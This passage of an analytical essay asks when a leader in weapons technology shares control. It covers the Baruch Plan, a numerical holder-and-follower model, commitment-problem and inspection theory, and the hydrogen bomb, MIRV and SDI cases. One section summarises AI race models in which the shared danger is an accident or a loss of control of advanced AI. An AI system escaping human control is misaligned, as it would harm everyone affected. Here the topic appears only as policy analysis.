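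But Goldschmidt also says that most of the experts still had to convince their governments. The scientists were sincere, but we can't infer from this that the Senate would have ratified a treaty handing Oak Ridge to an international body, or that Truman would have asked it to. The Soviet Union refused first, so the United States never had to decide.

### Could the talks have ended differently?

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded in placing atomic energy under international control. The United States could have presented the Acheson-Lilienthal report without Baruch's changes, which would have removed the quarrel over the veto and made it harder for Gromyko to claim that the Americans were rewriting the UN Charter. But the original report had the same order of stages, in which foreign surveyors would arrive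 before the United States gave up its bombs, so Gromyko's objection to the stages would still have applied.

Changing the plan's stages would have tested Soviet intentions better. Truman could have offered to stop making bombs on the day the uranium survey began, and to dismantle some of his stockpile as inspectors gained access to Soviet sites. So few bombs were involved that a pause in 1946 would have done the United States little harm in the first year. Stalin might have refused, or accepted and cheated, but Washington would have learned more from his answer than it did from his rejection of a plan that required him to go first.

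The Soviet Union could also have acted differently by offering its inspection scheme in June 1946, before the UNAEC's majority had committed itself to international ownership and while some American officials still hoped for a deal. It waited until June 1947, and Goldschmidt thought at the time that the delay had wasted most of the offer's value.

Goldschmidt's own counterfactual is more modest. He doubts that either the United States or the Soviet Union would have renounced the bomb in 1948, and thinks it very unlikely that they could have finished a treaty before the Soviet test. But if the majority had taken the Soviet proposals of 1947 seriously, he thinks the talks might have led to an early non-proliferation treaty. The two countries would each have kept a small number of bombs, and everyone else would have accepted inspection before either country had a hydrogen bomb. This requires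 much less trust than the other possibilities, because neither side would have had to disarm completely. It still depends on the Soviet Union having meant its offer, and Goldschmidt admits that Soviet leaders may have made it only because they were sure the West would reject it.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough to prevent an agreement. The two governments' interests clashed around the world, and their distrust of each other had grown since early 1945. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, removing the veto clause or replacing Baruch would have changed little. But a single failure is not enough evidence to determine which causes were decisive, or whether a monopolist who stopped production first would have received a better answer. Stimson had proposed something close to this in September 1945, but Truman never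 offered it to Stalin.

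## Under what conditions will a leader share?

A leader has reason to share control if it expects an agreement to be worth more than keeping its monopoly until it ends and then racing. That depends on how soon the monopoly will end, how bad the race would be and how likely the other side is to cheat. The follower must also prefer the agreement to catching up by itself. Even an agreement that would benefit both sides can fail, because neither can be sure the other will keep it once power has shifted.

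### The holder's choice in numbers

A small model illustrates how these considerations weigh against each other. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of what the bomb was worth to anyone in 1946.

Suppose a year of monopoly is worth m to the holder, a year of an arms race r, and a year under a kept agreement c. The holder cares less about the distant future, so it values each year at d times the year before, where d is a discount factor below 1. It expects its monopoly to last T years. Keeping the monopoly is then worth, on average per year,

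m(1 − d^T) + r d^T

where d^T is the weight the holder puts on everything after the monopoly ends. Sharing is worth c.

Let m = 1, c = 0.6 and d = 0.9. The table compares an ordinary arms race (r = 0.2) with one that puts both sides in danger (r = −0.6).

| Expected monopoly | Value of a race year | Keeping | Sharing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.6 | Share |
| 20 years | 0.2 | 0.903 | 0.6 | Keep |
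| 4 years | −0.6 | −0.050 | 0.6 | Share |
| 20 years | −0.6 | 0.805 | 0.6 | Keep |

Keeping and sharing are equally good when d^T = (m − c)/(m − r). With r = 0.2, that T is about 6.6 years. In 1945, officials in Washington were divided between estimates of roughly four years and twenty. Sharing is better under the shorter estimate and keeping is better under the longer one, so two officials who agreed completely about the value of peace could still have given the president opposite advice. A president unsure which estimate was right would have needed to be about 71% confident in the shorter one before sharing looked better.

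The gain from sharing is also easily lost. Suppose the other side might cheat from the start, and being cheated is worth −0.4 a year to the holder. At T = 4, a 12.5% chance of cheating cancels the whole gain. If the holder caught the cheating after one year and went back to racing, it would lose less and could accept a risk of about 27%.

Greater fear of the race makes sharing more attractive. With r = −0.6, the break-even point rises to about 13 years. The holder could also accept a higher risk of being cheated. Even if being cheated became worse by the same amount as racing, the chance of it would have to reach 36% to cancel the gain from sharing at T = 4. Impatience favours keeping the monopoly. If d falls to 0.8 in the ordinary race, the break-even point drops to about three years, and even a holder who believed the four-year estimate would keep the bomb.

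The model leaves out domestic politics, allies and preventive attack, and it treats sharing as all or nothing. It also takes T as fixed, although a follower may work harder if the holder threatens it, as Stimson expected the Soviet Union to do.

The most important omission is the holder's option to wait. A holder that expects a four-year monopoly could keep it for three years and share at the start of the fourth, which would be worth 0.708, more than sharing at once. But waiting is better only if the follower will still accept the same terms when it is about to get the weapon, and if the holder can tell when that is. The Americans could not tell, and by 1949 the talks could not have produced an agreement quickly.

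### Why the follower may refuse

The follower makes a similar calculation. Suppose it gets nothing from the holder's monopoly and 0.2 a year from a race in which both have the weapon. Refusing a deal is then worth 0.131 if it expects to catch up in four years, but only 0.024 if it expects to need twenty. The follower would accept a permanently inferior position worth 0.1 a year only in the second case. So a short monopoly makes the holder more willing to share but the follower harder to satisfy.

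A deal is still possible in the four-year case, because one worth 0.6 to each side beats what either would get alone. But the holder has to offer nearly equal terms, and it may not want to while it is ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

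Followers have reason to be suspicious, because governments do use arms control to get ahead. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, and have usually pursued several of these aims at once. Maurer finds all three in the Nixon administration's handling of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A holder may sincerely want both to prevent a war and to stay ahead, and the follower can't easily tell how much each aim matters to it.

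### Promises that power shifts undo

Even if the two sides find terms that both prefer to a race, they face a commitment problem when one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can enforce it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses this problem to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows too strong. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe it, but both know that the rising state will demand more once it is stronger.

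In Fearon's explanation, a declining state goes to war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. It may not expect its rival to attack, and neither side has to be unusually greedy or misread the other.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts, in a single round, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose war would destroy a fraction f of what two patient states are competing for, and waiting would cut one state's chance of winning by s. That state does better to attack now if s(1 − f) is greater than f. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, attacking is better only if waiting would cut the state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size, because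 the rising state can compensate the declining one along the way.

The same reasoning explains why a holder's promise to disarm last is hard to believe. By the time the Americans were due to give up their bombs under the stages proposed in 1946, the Soviet Union would have had little left to bargain with. The Americans could then have asked for more concessions before disarming, without attacking or openly breaking the treaty. Even if Truman was sincere in 1946, he could not bind a later president who was tempted to do this.

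Fearon describes a similar problem before the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. This led to a costly war that, in Fearon's account, both sides wanted to avoid.

These historical cases illustrate the theory, but neither Fearon nor Powell tests it on a large sample. Fearon also qualifies the best-known example, Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their fear therefore made them more willing to risk war, but it was probably not the only cause.

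Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government chooses, and not from economic growth. If its rivals can see the investment, they can deter it by threatening to attack before it pays off. If they can't, the government may be tempted to build new weapons in secret and present its rivals with a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. On this argument, even a state with no secret programme may be attacked, because it may be unable to prove that it has none.

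### Enough transparency, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection often fails as a remedy for hidden programmes because of a transparency-security trade-off. Inspection intrusive enough to reveal cheating may also reveal where a country is weak and how to attack it.

In the model, one state might arm secretly and the other might monitor it. For a deal to be possible, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state won't do better by using that information to attack or arm. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than this limit allows, the two states can't make a deal.

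A state's temptation to cheat depends on how quickly it could succeed and how much it would gain. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when both sides already have many. If monitoring had no military side effects, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

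They test the argument on three sets of cases:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** The United States could not monitor Iraq's weapons programmes from outside and wanted very intrusive inspections. It was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. The security office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were places where he lived. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at almost exactly these sites, and Washington took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons it no longer had.
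- **The great powers between the world wars.** Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers were enough to check naval limits, and governments agreed on some. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspections. Britain opposed these, partly because they would have shown France how few military supplies it had.
- **The United States and the Soviet Union.** A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s, when the American proposal was for inspections anywhere at any time. They succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections, which included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

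The comparisons within each period are the best part of this evidence, because the same governments made deals on some weapons and not on others. But Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on the reasons officials gave, and an official who dislikes a treaty can always say that inspectors would see too much. Their account of the 1980s suggests this happened. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and then accepted inspection.

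Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have proved it, and that American investigators did cover the country after the invasion, at modest cost. They argue that the obstacle was what else the inspectors would have learned. This seems to explain Iraq's behaviour better, though the investigators had an easier task than inspectors would have had, because the regime had already fallen.

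More information can also show that there is no deal to make. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain that it could not satisfy Hitler. A thorough inspection of the Soviet Union in 1946 might have reassured the Americans or confirmed that Stalin was building a bomb as fast as he could.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will respond when it catches another cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) disputes this, arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. In the worked model above, catching a cheat after a year raised the acceptable risk from 12.5% to 27%, but only because the holder then resumed racing. A holder that hesitates for five years loses most of the benefit of early detection.

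### Telling civilian from military use

Two variables explain much of why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, checking compliance with a treaty requires closer inspection.

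The other factor is how deeply the technology is woven into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at an isolated atomic plant learn mostly about atomic energy. If they inspect a technology used in every factory and military unit, they can also learn about everything else there, so each inspection exposes more of the host's secrets.

Political scientists have tested these variables on 24 weapons technologies. Because some technologies changed over time, they examined 29 cases, which fall into four groups:

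| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Inspection is risky but less necessary. Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable. Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements almost always fail. Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970 |

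The most useful evidence comes from technologies that moved between groups. In the 1960s, few satellites had both civilian and military uses, and the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, many spacecraft had both uses, and armies and businesses increasingly depended on them. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair it or, in principle, to disable it.

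The missile talks are a less clear case. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of 1972. In the 24-technology comparison, the explanation is instead a change in the missiles, which the superpowers had moved into underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch sites. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

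Nuclear technology falls in a middle group, where agreement is difficult but possible. This grouping is consistent with many countries' acceptance of inspections after 1968. When West German officials discussed the inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage but did not mention risks to their other military forces. But the grouping doesn't explain why the 1946 talks failed, since the uses of atomic energy were just as narrow then. The technology affects how hard an agreement is to reach, but it doesn't determine whether governments reach one.

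### What stages, reciprocity and guarantees can repair

Breaking a deal into smaller stages is the usual answer to a commitment problem, and theory partly supports it. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, they never fight. If one concession shifts it suddenly, as when a state gives up a mountain pass, bargaining can break down. Powell calculates that the sudden shift has to be fairly large to make war certain, at least 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize.

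In 1946 the United States could have dismantled its bombs a few at a time, but the Soviet Union could not have revealed the location of a secret factory gradually. Giving up the last few bombs is also a large step, because having two bombs when a rival has none is very different from having 102 when the rival has 100.

Small steps also don't guarantee a fair result. In Fearon's territorial model, the weaker state avoids war by repeatedly ceding territory, and each concession leaves it no better off than fighting would. A follower has a better alternative if it can refuse to negotiate and build its own weapon, and it may do so.

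Reciprocal steps work when a state that has been cheated can respond in the next round. In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Repeating the situation doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. In 1946 there were too few bombs for either side to destroy the other overnight, so there was more room for trial and error than after the hydrogen bomb.

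Reciprocity helps more when the two sides doubt each other's intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* models two states that don't know whether their interests conflict. If the declining state takes limited precautions, the rising state has less to gain from faking cooperation, which makes its cooperative steps more believable. A holder of the technology could therefore keep some protection while it tests the other side. This doesn't help when both sides already know their goals conflict.

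Outsiders can help guarantee an agreement by monitoring it or by enforcing it. A neutral monitor can tell each side whether the other is complying without revealing anything else it sees, which would in principle remove the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides have to believe the monitor is impartial and that the other side has not infiltrated it, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. An outside enforcer would solve the commitment problem, but it would have to be strong enough to punish the most powerful state in the agreement, and no such enforcer existed for the United States and the Soviet Union.

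States can sometimes make sharing credible by transferring sources of power, such as territory. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to hand over some of its new strength, and that European powers used to compensate one another for territorial gains to avoid preventive wars. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan similarly proposed spreading atomic plants among countries. Once built, the plants would have protected other states even if the Americans broke their word, but the plan offered no protection during the transition.

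### When the race endangers everyone

In the worked model, a monopolist afraid of the race will share control even if it expects its monopoly to last ten years, but not if it expects twenty. Models of races with a shared danger explain why rivals may race despite it. Most are about advanced AI, where the danger is an accident or loss of control that harms the winner as well as the loser.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of a technology race in 2016. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, several teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A lower level gives a team a better chance of finishing first, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Each team also has a degree of enmity, which is how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At zero enmity,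 a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, so it has no reason to cut safety. At full enmity, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so every team has a strong reason to cut safety. The teams choose only once, so they can't punish one another or build trust.

Stafford and co-authors (2022) combine an arms race with features of a patent race, in which progress is uncertain and the first to finish gains most. According to Hatz, they find that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. They also find that safety research can increase the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If this is right, a holder that shares technical information without agreeing on limits could increase the danger by helping its rival catch up.

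*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies. Each chooses how much of its compute (specialised chips and data centres) to devote to making its systems more capable. A catastrophe would hurt all three, but each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

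Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the comparisons between them are more informative. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Sharing can work better than slowing down alone. If all three companies published every advance at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real publication is late and incomplete, and also reaches foreign rivals.

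Greater danger can lead to less racing. Gan summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down together.

People in a laboratory game behaved much as these models would suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants choosing between safe and unsafe development responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The game was far simpler than a contest between governments, but it suggests that a holder should worry about how a trailing rival will behave as well as its own choices.

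### Conditions for sharing

Friendly relations are not on the list below. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Domestic change can also open the way. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can lead adversaries to cooperate. Such changes are hard to predict, so the list covers only the bargain itself. A leader is more likely to share, and a follower to accept, when:

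1. The leader expects to lose its advantage soon, and cares about what happens afterwards.
2. The leader fears an uncontrolled race more than it values staying ahead.
3. The follower gets more from the agreement than it expects to get by catching up.
4. The two sides can exchange concessions in steps small enough that neither is helpless if the other stops.
5. Each side can check the other without learning how to attack it.
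6. A side that discovers cheating is able and willing to respond before the cheating pays off.

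## Did later leaders in weapons technology offer to stop or to share?

Between 1949 and 1986 the United States was ahead in three more weapons technologies, and each time someone in its government proposed holding back or sharing. In 1949 two of Truman's scientific advisers suggested a mutual pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, but nobody presented the idea to him. In 1970 Washington and Moscow each offered to limit missiles with several warheads, on terms that suited only itself. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with Mikhail Gorbachev, but Gorbachev did not believe him. The two countries did agree to limit missile defences in 1972, when neither was far ahead.

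### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American officials wanted a much bigger weapon to restore their country's lead. Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October he urged his fellow commissioners to start an intensive effort on a hydrogen bomb, with as much money and talent as the first atomic bomb had taken if necessary. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice.

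Nobody yet knew how to build the weapon, called the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that a fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, almost certainly with help from tritium, a rarer form made in reactors. The committee gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more of it, so the only limit on the explosion was the size of bomb that a ship or aircraft could carry. Even a bomb small enough for an aircraft might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and damage hundreds of square miles.

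None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the Super. They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and that atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply if the Soviet Union used a Super. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, with the American commitment depending on the Soviet reply.

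The committee still supported other nuclear weapons. In the same report, it called for more work on tactical atomic weapons and asked the AEC to study building more plants for fissile material. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that several members had supported work on the Super until shortly before the meeting. Fermi had urged that work since early 1947, and even in October 1949 he reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did.

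### Why a test ban needed no inspectors

Fermi and Rabi thought their pledge could work "even without control machinery", because other countries would probably detect a test. The committee had pointed out that only a full explosion would show whether a design worked, so a government that kept the pledge could still work on the theory but could not be confident that it had a weapon.

An explosion of that size would also have been very hard to hide. It throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, and winds carry it far beyond the testing country's borders. American aircraft over the Pacific had just picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Monitoring debris would not have revealed where a country kept its factories and air bases, so a test ban would have avoided most of the transparency-security trade-off.

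The scheme's weakness was that it would have caught a violator only after a successful test. Fermi and Rabi answered that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later compared the tests each side carried out and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test, they would have had time to match it.

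In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a treaty without inspectors that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This is good evidence that governments could accept such a treaty, although by then all three had hydrogen bombs and could still test underground.

### Truman's decision

The AEC's five commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. They told Truman in a report, reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they usually decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the military but could not settle this question alone. Truman asked for advice from Acheson, now secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and Lilienthal, now chairman of the AEC.

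The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. By mid-January Truman had told aides that this made sense to him. On 31 January 1950, the three advisers met with him for seven minutes and recommended going ahead. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the others nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

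McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to President Kennedy, described this meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman was right to build the bomb rather than give it up alone, but that someone should also have presented him with the option of a mutual ban on tests. Acheson could not understand why Stalin would follow an American example, and according to Bundy, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason. Fermi and Rabi's proposal did not depend on Stalin following an example, but Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to explain it further.

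Secrecy was part of the reason. Truman wanted to decide before the public began to argue about the bomb, so only a few people took part in the debate. The committee's members did not lobby for their views. The failure of the Baruch Plan also made a simpler agreement harder to propose. Oppenheimer warned a State Department official that any plan less binding than the existing American one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

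### The proposal to postpone the first test

In early 1951 the physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. Earlier designs relied on the heat of a fission bomb to ignite the fusion fuel, while the new one used radiation from the fission bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density. The AEC scheduled a full-scale test for 1 November 1952.

That spring Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. Bundy was their secretary. Acheson had expected them to study long-term possibilities, but they proposed postponing the test and seeking a ban on all hydrogen bomb tests. They argued that a successful American test would push Soviet scientists to work harder and prove to them that the bomb was possible. They also thought the weapon might leave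 the United States worse off, because the Western allies had more large cities to lose. They believed the United States had enough atomic bombs to risk waiting.

The experts who met the panel in June disagreed on whether the Soviet Union would develop the weapon regardless of what the United States did. The minutes, which Bundy (1952) enclosed with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, do not name the witnesses. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason for delay because he thought it clear that Moscow would develop the weapon in any case. A scientist replied that American success was bound to stimulate Soviet work greatly, and that the Soviet Union would not necessarily have gone ahead without it.

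The same minutes show how much thinking about inspection had changed since 1946. Two technical experts told the panel that a few hundred inspectors, about as many as Barnard and colleagues had wanted for one enrichment plant, could make sure the whole Soviet Union had no major secret arms programme. The inspectors would need to be free to go anywhere if they gave a reason, visit any declared arms plant, and question supervisors. The experts assumed a much more thorough initial survey, and they were concerned only with detecting a programme large enough to matter. By 1952 no responsible American commander thought a dozen hidden bombs were enough to win a war, though in 1946 they would have seemed enough.

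Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, gave Acheson the main arguments against the test ban. He had sat in on the panel's first discussions, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Nitze expected the Soviet Union to use a ban to catch up in secret and then break it, and he doubted that detection from outside would always be good enough. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into disarmament talks.

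In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed the panel's proposal at a meeting of the National Security Council. Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal, and the test went ahead on 1 November. The device weighed about 80 tons and was too large to use as a weapon. Officials had estimated that it would take another 18 months to begin stockpiling bombs.

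### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in a group that began studying the problem in 1948, proposed a design that autumn with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. Soviet records opened in the 1990s show that the government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement may have sped up the work.

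The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's design in August 1953, with an explosion about one twenty-fifth as powerful as the American one of 1952. In November 1955 it tested a bomb that used compression in much the same way as the American design. York argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the Soviet Union would probably have taken much longer to develop this second bomb if its scientists had not learned from the American test that a much better method existed.

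The test may even have revealed part of the method. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the fallout could have shown Soviet scientists that the fuel had been strongly compressed. It notes that the British learned the secret this way from the Soviet test of 1955. Most evidence suggests, however, that Soviet equipment was not good enough for this analysis in 1952. Spying does not fully explain how the Soviets learned the method either. Fuchs had passed on American ideas up to 1946, but the design he knew about did not work, and Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, disputed that these ideas could have led straight to a usable weapon.

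Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in both cases. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is less damaging to the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, because the United States could have resumed work as soon as it detected a Soviet test. Stalin might well have refused the pledge or prepared to break it, but asking him would have been much less risky than the Americans thought.

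### Missiles with several warheads

The next American lead was in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small steerable stage, which releases them one by one towards different targets. The Americans wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, since a system that could stop a few warheads could not stop hundreds. The United States flew its first two MIRV missiles on 16 August 1968, when the Soviet Union was still working on a cruder type whose warheads all fell in the same area.

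President Lyndon Johnson had hoped to announce arms talks that month, but he called them off when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969, the Americans had been testing for more than a year.

The delay mattered because MIRVs are much easier to detect in tests than after deployment. Radars and ships can track several warheads as they separate and come down in different places. Once a missile is in its silo, satellite photographs can show the lid but not how many warheads are inside. A ban without inspectors therefore had to stop testing before either side was sure its missiles worked.

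Senator Edward Brooke of Massachusetts proposed a mutual halt to MIRV tests in 1969. On 9 April 1970 the Senate passed a broader, nonbinding resolution by 72 votes to 6, asking President Richard Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the talks, also wanted a MIRV ban, but the Joint Chiefs opposed one. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger made the decision.

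The two governments made their offers in Vienna that spring:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on site | Required | None |

The American terms would have stopped Soviet engineers from ever testing a MIRV, while the United States could go on making a design it had already flown. If the treaty collapsed, only the Americans would have had MIRVs ready to install. The United States also asked for inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had consistently refused to admit. Under the Soviet terms, Soviet engineers could have caught up by testing, and nobody could have checked the production ban without going into factories. As in 1946, each government offered a deal that would have left it better placed if the other side broke its word. The obvious compromise, a ban on testing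 and deployment without inspectors, would still have preserved the American advantage.

The United States began deploying MIRVs in June 1970, two months after the Senate vote. An interim agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years but did not limit warheads per missile. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Its missiles were bigger, and the largest could carry eight or more warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman III. By the end of the decade, American officials were warning that Soviet warheads could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in their silos.

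Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs. His regret shows that the American lead was worth less than he had expected, but not that the two sides could have agreed to a ban. The Soviet Union never offered to stop testing while it was behind, and it had little reason to.

The same talks did produce a treaty limiting missile defences, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. Each country could have two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Neither side had much to lose by signing. The Soviet Union had a small system around Moscow, and the American system, still under construction, had survived a Senate challenge in 1969 by a single vote. Both systems were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads, which MIRVs made much cheaper.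 Compliance was also easy to check, because missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. The treaty removed much of the original reason for American MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Within days he suggested that a future president could offer the finished system to the Soviet Union, to prove that neither country still needed its missiles. He repeated the idea in a 1984 presidential debate, and his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected that the United States should not give its most advanced technology to its main rival.

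Reagan made the offer more specific in a letter to Gorbachev on 25 July 1986. Both countries would limit themselves to research, development and testing for five years. After that, a country that wanted to deploy defences would have to propose a plan to share their benefits and eliminate ballistic missiles. If the two could not agree on the plan within two years, either could deploy after giving six months' notice. The holder would therefore have had to offer a plan, but would not have had to share anything if the follower rejected it.

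Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, in Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They nearly agreed to halve their strategic weapons in five years, and discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree only if the United States kept to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years and confined its work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused because he thought this would end the programme, and the summit closed without a deal.

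According to both governments' records of the conversations, Reagan said he was willing to write sharing into a treaty, and that he would have rejected SDI himself if it could not be shared. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously. He said the United States would not even sell his country oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery, so sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution". He also asked why anyone would need defences once the missiles were gone. Reagan compared them to the gas masks that countries had kept after outlawing poison gas, as protection against a cheat or a madman.

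Gorbachev had good reason to doubt Reagan's offer to share a missile shield, because Washington had spent years persuading its allies to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Soviet planners also worried that an imperfect shield, useless against a full attack, might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. If the United States had the shield even a year or two earlier, the Soviet Union would be in danger until it was shared. A working system was also many years away, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989. A treaty could have legally bound later presidents, but the Soviet Union could not have enforced it.

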